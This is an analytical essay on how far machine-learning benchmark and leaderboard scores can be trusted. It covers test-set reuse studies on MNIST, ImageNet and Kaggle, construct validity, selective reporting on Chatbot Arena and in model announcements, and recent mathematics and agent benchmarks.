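A cleaner test needs fresh data from exactly the same source, and MNIST happened to have some. Its creators had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the others disappeared. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the government archive behind MNIST, refining their image processing until its output on the training digits matched the known ones almost pixel for pixel. They then trained several kinds of model on the MNIST training set and compared their errors:

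| Method | Official 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Neural network with 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |

After 25 years of use, the ranking had barely changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but their difference is small enough to be noise. Every error rate rose by less than half a percentage point, though some of the relative increases were large, with VGG-11 making 43 percent more mistakes per digit. Overfitting is one possible reason, but the official digits may also be a slightly easy sample, which would have lowered every method's error.

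Yadav and Bottou explain why a ranking of classifiers can remain reliable after their scores no longer are. Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170 on the same digits. Only the first is wrong on 40 digits, and only the second is wrong on 10. The comparison depends only on those 50 disagreements, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be luck. The second classifier's advantage would still be statistically significant after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, correcting for only 50 experiments widens the margin of error on the first classifier's error rate to half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two classifiers.

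Both studies concern images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and many with data other than images. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner at the end. If competitors overfit the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

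In the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within two points of zero and was positive about as often as negative. Five contests had larger gaps. One of these had a faulty split, and the others had very small test sets. One test set had 90 public examples, and another had recordings from only seven people. Some contests showed signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, but typically of less than one percentage point. The team suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

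They also question whether rules that limit the reuse of test sets do any good. Their data can't answer this, because Kaggle has such rules. It limits how often people can submit, and competitors know that a hidden test set will decide the prize, so they have good reason not to overfit to the public score. ImageNet researchers mostly tuned on public data without a hidden test set deciding a prize, so the ImageNet result is stronger evidence on this question, even though the new images didn't perfectly match the originals.

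### Two explanations for the mild effect

In all these studies, the inflation that overfitting could explain is closer to the 0.03 that theory gives for models fixed in advance than to the 0.3 it allows for adaptive models. Hardt and Recht discuss two reasons for this.

One explanation is that competing models are similar. Hardt and Recht call a set of models ζ-similar if, for any two models f and g where f has the lower empirical risk, the probability that f is wrong and g is right on the same example is at most ζ. When ζ is small, the better model seldom fails where the worse one succeeds. If two models succeed on nearly the same images, a lucky test set raises both scores about equally, so testing the second model adds little chance of a misleadingly high score. The random lists in the majority-vote attack are about as dissimilar as predictors of equal accuracy can be.

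In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, measured a simpler kind of similarity: the probability that two models are either both right or both wrong. Across the 66 ImageNet models it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.62 if the models had made their mistakes independently. All the models were right on the same 27.8 percent of the images and wrong on the same 4.7 percent. With 50,000 test images, the standard calculation allows 257,397 models, fixed in advance, while keeping the chance that any estimate is off by more than one percentage point to at most 5 percent. Accounting for similarity raises that number of models about fourfold.

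The theorem is less conclusive for adaptive choices, because it gives a better guarantee only if all the models a researcher *might* have submitted, after any sequence of scores, fall into sufficiently few groups of similar models. Measurements on 66 published models don't establish that. Similarity does seem to explain another part of the evidence, the near-linear relation between models' accuracies on two test sets. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) proves that sufficiently similar models must show this relation unless the data change a great deal.

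The other explanation is what Hardt and Recht call the leaderboard principle, that researchers care only whether a model beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt turned this into an algorithm for running contests, the Ladder:

1. Choose a margin η and set the best error so far, R₀, to infinity.
2. When submission number t arrives, compute its empirical risk on the hidden test labels.
3. If this is below Rₜ₋₁ − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best, Rₜ.
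4. Otherwise publish the old best, Rₜ₋₁, again.

Suppose the best entry has made 300 mistakes on 10,000 digits and the required margin is 50. A submission with 290 mistakes leaves the leaderboard at 300, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not beat the best entry by the required margin. A submission with 245 mistakes changes the published figure to 250.

Since errors can't fall below zero, the best score can improve only about 1/η times. This greatly reduces the number of possible feedback histories a competitor could see, and so the number of models the union bound has to cover. With a well-chosen margin, the published best score is within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest risk among the submissions so far. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples and only 0.13 for a million submissions. The drawback is that most competitors never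 learn their exact scores.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the data. The majority-vote attack gained little against it, and on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's system. They suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the record are unknowingly running the Ladder.

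This is only partly convincing as a description of research practice. Journals and conferences may filter out models that fail to beat the record, but their builders have seen the exact scores and can use them to design the next model. Researchers also publish gains much smaller than any sensible margin. Hardt and Recht themselves do not think that similarity and the leaderboard principle fully explain the lack of overfitting. Mania and colleagues mention other possible explanations and point to evidence that a test set with many categories is harder to overfit.

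### What the results mean for statistical advice

In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), Recht draws on this record to attack the textbook account of model size. That account splits a model's expected squared error into bias (how far its predictions are off on average) and variance (how much they change with the training sample). Textbooks commonly teach that larger models reduce bias but increase variance. Recht accepts the split as a mathematical identity but denies that it implies a trade-off, since both terms can be zero. He calls the advice people draw from the supposed trade-off "downright harmful", because large neural networks predict well on new data.

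Elsewhere Recht includes the warning against checking a test set too often in a list of "terrible advice". He recommends collecting as much data as possible, splitting it, finding many models that fit the training set perfectly, and choosing the one with the lowest test error, a step the "vault" was supposed to prevent.

The experiments support that step for ranking ordinary models on a large test set. They give less support to reporting the winner's test error as its risk, since the errors on the lost digits were all somewhat higher. The old advice still holds for small test sets, since with 100 examples, even 1,000 models fixed in advance could produce a gap of order 0.26. Recht's case against theory is weaker here than his case against the textbooks' advice. The worst-case bound was a poor forecast, but the formula for models fixed in advance was a fair guide to the results, and the explanations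 he and his colleagues offer refine the same calculation.

In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes a conference discussion of whether leaderboards invite p-hacking. Mayo holds that a claim is unwarranted if little has been done to find its flaws. Ben Jantzen, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, argued that leaderboards fail this standard because competitors can probe them until an algorithm looks better than it is. Mayo replied that contests have safeguards such as hidden data and limits on submissions. Recht, who was in the audience, seemed to think even these were unnecessary. Mayo was not convinced that climbing a leaderboard amounts to p-hacking, but she noted that Recht's formal analysis allows for overfitting and that he admits he has "no idea why" it doesn't appear.

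Mayo also noticed that the Kaggle study often reports low p-values when it tests for a difference between public and private scores. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably answer that some of the test sets are so large that a trivial difference is statistically significant, and that their significance test treats submissions as independent when many come from the same software. By Mayo's standard, though, the 2019 experiments are the best defence of leaderboards, because fresh data could easily have shown that years of progress were an illusion and did not. That defence covers only the benchmarks and contests that someone has checked, so a researcher with a new benchmark can't assume it applies.

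Hardt draws a narrower lesson in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Model rankings carry over between datasets, but accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar, so he regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Its makers trained the main network architectures of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

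That comparison gave every design the same training data. But companies train language models on different and often undisclosed text, some of which may contain the test questions. A model may therefore rank higher because of its training data, and replications with image classifiers cannot rule that out.

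## What a leaderboard score cannot establish

The replication experiments tested for one flaw in benchmarks, test-set overfitting, and found little of it. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures in machine learning. They distinguish flaws within a benchmark from a second problem, that progress on the benchmark may not carry over to related tasks. Recht's warnings about leaderboards mostly concern this second problem, where people can infer too much even from an accurate score.

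### Data from other sources

A test score estimates a model's error on new data from the same source. Hardt and Recht see no good reason to expect the model to do as well on data from anywhere else. Even on a new test set built to closely replicate ImageNet's, every model lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

MNIST is an early example of the problem. In the government's original collection, the training digits came from 2,000 census employees and the test digits from 500 high school students. MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups and split them again, which made the test error a sound estimate for the mixture. But the new leaderboard could not show how well a program trained on the employees' handwriting would read the students', which the original split could have tested.

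Differences between sources matter more when a dataset leaves out the people on whom a system fails. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that two standard datasets for facial analysis consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned faces. They built a balanced dataset and found that commercial software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. An average can hide such a gap. Suppose a program errs on 1 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 30 percent of darker-skinned ones. If only one test face in twenty is darker-skinned, the program's overall error rate is about 2.5 percent, compared with 15.5 percent on a balanced test set.

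### Comparisons with people

Researchers often compare a model's score with "human accuracy", but they have tended to measure human accuracy casually. In 1991, three experiments on the same set of postal digits found human error rates of 2.5, 1.51 and 2.37 percent.

The best-known figure of this kind is the 5.1 percent human error rate on ImageNet, where an error means that the correct category was not among the labeller's five guesses. The figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on 100 and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12 percent. Sampling error is about one percentage point either way for the first person and four for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In 2015, researchers used the 5.1 percent figure when they announced that their model was the first to surpass human-level performance.

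Hardt and Recht describe a later, more careful investigation, which found that only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. On the 590 categories that are objects, this labeller did much better than any model, with an error rate below 1 percent. The labeller's error rate was below 1.3 percent when only the dog breeds were left out. Some breeds are so hard to tell apart that the researchers had to consult the American Kennel Club.

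The 2015 model had therefore beaten one person at a task that depended partly on telling dog breeds apart. Hardt and Recht even doubt whether "human accuracy" is a meaningful quantity. That seems too strong, since the later investigation made an informative comparison by specifying the labeller and the categories, but "human-level" means little without those details.

### What the labels measure

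Even a flawless score on the right population can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability or property it is said to measure. A good mathematics exam has high construct validity because students with more mathematical ability tend to get higher marks.

Hardt and Recht's main example of a failure is a program that predicts whether someone will commit a crime. No dataset records who committed crimes. Datasets record, at best, whom the police arrested and the courts convicted, which depends heavily on where the police look. Suppose 10 percent of the people in each of two districts commit an offence, and the police catch 40 percent of the offenders in one district and 10 percent in the other. The arrest rates are 4 percent and 1 percent, so a program that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as four times more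 likely to offend than people in the second. The test set cannot reveal the mistake, because its labels are also arrests. More data makes the problem worse in one respect, because the program learns the flawed label more precisely.

Many labels fall between this one and something as clear as tomorrow's closing value of a stock index. In one public credit dataset, "default" covers anyone who paid an account 90 days late or acquired a new collection agency account during the period. A lender who cares only about unpaid loans would be predicting something broader than intended.

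A benchmark can have valid labels and still pose a badly chosen task. American courts can record accurately whether a defendant failed to appear, and some reformers want models to predict failures to appear so that judges know whom to jail before trial. Defendants often miss court because they have no transport or childcare, or cannot leave work. A settlement in Harris County, Texas, includes measures to address these causes. A leaderboard for predicting absences compares only predictive models, so it would not have led anyone to remedies such as providing bus fare.

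### Outcomes that may be unpredictable

The Fragile Families Challenge failed to produce accurate predictions even though it was a well-organized contest, with one hidden data set for the leaderboard and another to choose the winner. Its six outcomes were school grades, the child's grit, eviction, the household's material hardship, and the caregiver's layoff and participation in job training. The winning model predicted little more than the average outcome.

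A standard identity helps to explain how a large competition can achieve so little. Let Y be the outcome, X the data about a family, f(X) a prediction, and m(X) the average outcome among all families with the same data. The expected squared error is then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

Competitors can reduce only the last term. The other term is the variation in outcomes among families that look identical in the data, which no method can predict from X. If that variation accounts for most of the error, a thousand teams will do little better than one.

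The leaderboard shows only the sum, so we cannot tell from it which term was large. The data had 12,942 variables, though 2,358 had the same value for every family, mostly because of redactions for privacy and ethical reasons. Excluding blanks, there were still about 3,500 recorded values per family. With so many facts about only 4,242 children, competitors may have failed to learn patterns that exist. By Recht's own argument, failed attempts cannot establish that an outcome is unpredictable. The contest did establish that hundreds of motivated researchers could not predict these outcomes well from these data, which is important for any agency planning to use such predictions.

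### From shared datasets to human exams

Recht's recent warnings are about a change in the tests themselves, which he traces in *Benchmarking Culture* through OpenAI's language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI presented GPT-2 as a general-purpose predictor but supported the claim with fairly standard datasets and metrics. For GPT-3, it used less clearly defined evaluations, though it still published tables of scores. It released GPT-4 with what Recht calls a press release formatted like a paper, promoting the model's results on standardized tests for people.

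In what Recht calls "generalist" evaluation, people judge one model by its results on many tasks or on human exams, with no common dataset and training set. The holdout method gives little support to the conclusions people draw from these results. A score on a law exam may fairly estimate the model's score on more questions by the same examiners. The claim that the model can do a lawyer's work depends on construct validity, which is whether the exam measures that ability. Exam results are informative about people because someone who can answer hard questions can usually do many easier things that the exam leaves out, but nobody can assume this of a program.

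Recht and Raji define evaluation as comparing a system's performance with the expectations people have stated for it, which fits both kinds of test. They adapted this definition from Peter Rossi, who wrote about evaluating social programmes. An evaluator of a job-training scheme, for instance, would state how much the scheme should raise earnings and then measure whether it did.

Recht thinks that reporting an average turns evaluation into statistical prediction, even though the definition does not mention prediction. If a system scores s₁, …, sₙ on n cases, their average is the number c that minimizes Σ(sᵢ − c)². Someone who reports the average as the system's performance is therefore giving the best single guess, by squared error, at the result on each case. Machine learning consists of methods for making such errors small.

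Human exams also produce averages, but they leave the expectations vague. Recht says that, judging by the reaction, nobody can deny that GPT-4 surpassed people's expectations. That is probably true, but few people had stated those expectations beforehand, so by the definition it was hardly an evaluation.

Recht argues that research artifacts are now consumer products. Coders judge programming agents by experience, he says, while managers judge them by "fever dreams". He scoffs at nonprofits that claim to measure such agents objectively, and concludes that generative AI "will be evaluated with our wallets". As an example of the consequences, he cites Facebook (now Meta), whose model flopped on GPT-4-style evaluation. Recht writes that users disliked the model and that the company was caught cheating on its evaluations. It then spent $14 billion on hiring to try to recover.

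This is plausible as a forecast of which products will survive. But spending is a poor guide to what a system can do, because it also depends on price, advertising and habit. Buyers see the scores that companies choose to advertise, so their purchases are not an independent check on those scores.

### Private tests and selective scores

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, is meant to measure users' preferences directly. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength bᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at exp(bᵢ)/(exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)). A win against a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.

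*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the organizers let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4. Nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

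The highest of many scores tends to be too high, even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose 27 equally good variants each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen variant and discarding the old ones would remove this error. But the company may also have found the variant that best suits the voters' tastes, which is a real advantage and would remain in a new vote. Whether that variant is better at anything else is again a question of construct validity.

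Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 percent of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7 percent between them. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The holdout method would lead us to expect this, since training on data from the test's source usually helps. But ImageNet competitors all had the same training set, whereas a high Arena rating may partly reflect how many of the users' prompts a company has collected.

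Several members of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear too rarely. They disclose this and credit the organizers with maintaining a valuable service. They recommend a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Recht's account of competitive testing assumes that competitors can see what their rivals did, and both measures would restore that visibility.

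Companies can also choose which benchmarks to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven companies and research organizations highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2 percent were used by only one builder, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. Builders reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

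The builders also disagreed about what the scores meant. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7 percent of the releases that mentioned it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Builders kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, despite known errors. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60 percent of the mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

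Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve more to tell a story of progress than to compare models. The evidence for selective presentation is strong, but the 63.2 percent figure somewhat overstates the difficulty of comparison because it gives a benchmark that one company used once the same weight as AIME 2025, a mathematics test that appeared in 46.8 percent of the release announcements. The study also leaves out technical documents, where companies may report more results. In addition, outside evaluators can run the same test on many models.

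### Scores that tracked an ability

Recht's dismissal of objective measurement is least convincing where anyone can check the answer. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, first set aside 50 exceptionally difficult problems as Tier 4 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The best score on Tier 4 in July 2025 was about 5 percent. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

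These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and every error made its problem impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 percent on the old version, and a score of 5 percent would equal about 9 percent on problems without errors.

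OpenAI also had an unusual advantage. It had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this arrangement in a report on an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of the 48. A model that had only memorized the 28 solutions would have scored 58 percent on that 48-problem version.

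Better evidence of a score's validity comes from outside the benchmark, such as whether the score predicts something else we care about. In this period, AI began to prove theorems that mathematicians had sought to prove for decades. OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model helped solve long-standing open problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, made with AI assistance, and a reported formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean 4. The Tier 4 scores therefore tracked a real and important ability before most buyers could have noticed it.

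Evaluators have since moved closer to measuring that ability itself. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each within a fixed budget, in a language that lets a computer check the proof. Because the problems were unsolved, no solutions could have leaked. The benchmark also removes most of the worry about construct validity, since solving open problems is what it is supposed to measure.

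Agents that carry out long tasks can be scored, though it is harder. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7 percent at 75 minutes for its predecessor. Most older leaderboards reported success but not time. An agent's score also depends on the software that connects the model to the task. EconoTimes (2026) reports an extreme case from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organizers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter for the provider. Both measurements can be correct, but a model's score is incomplete without a description of the setup.

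Rankings also become less stable when evaluators combine unlike tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's combined index but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a programming assistant, even if every score behind it were accurate.

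Kelly and colleagues test models on 544 questions that, unlike those in Tier 4, most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, and all five could solve every family when allowed several tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent.

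Some of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, will get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The single-try score was accurate, but someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know how reliably it succeeds over repeated tries. The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

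Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because at least one of five models got them wrong in mid-2026, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection suits a search for weaknesses, but it means the 85.8 percent figure does not estimate reliability on ordinary easy tasks. The result still bears directly on generalist evaluation. A person who can solve research problems in mathematics does not need a separate test in counting mugs, but a model may.
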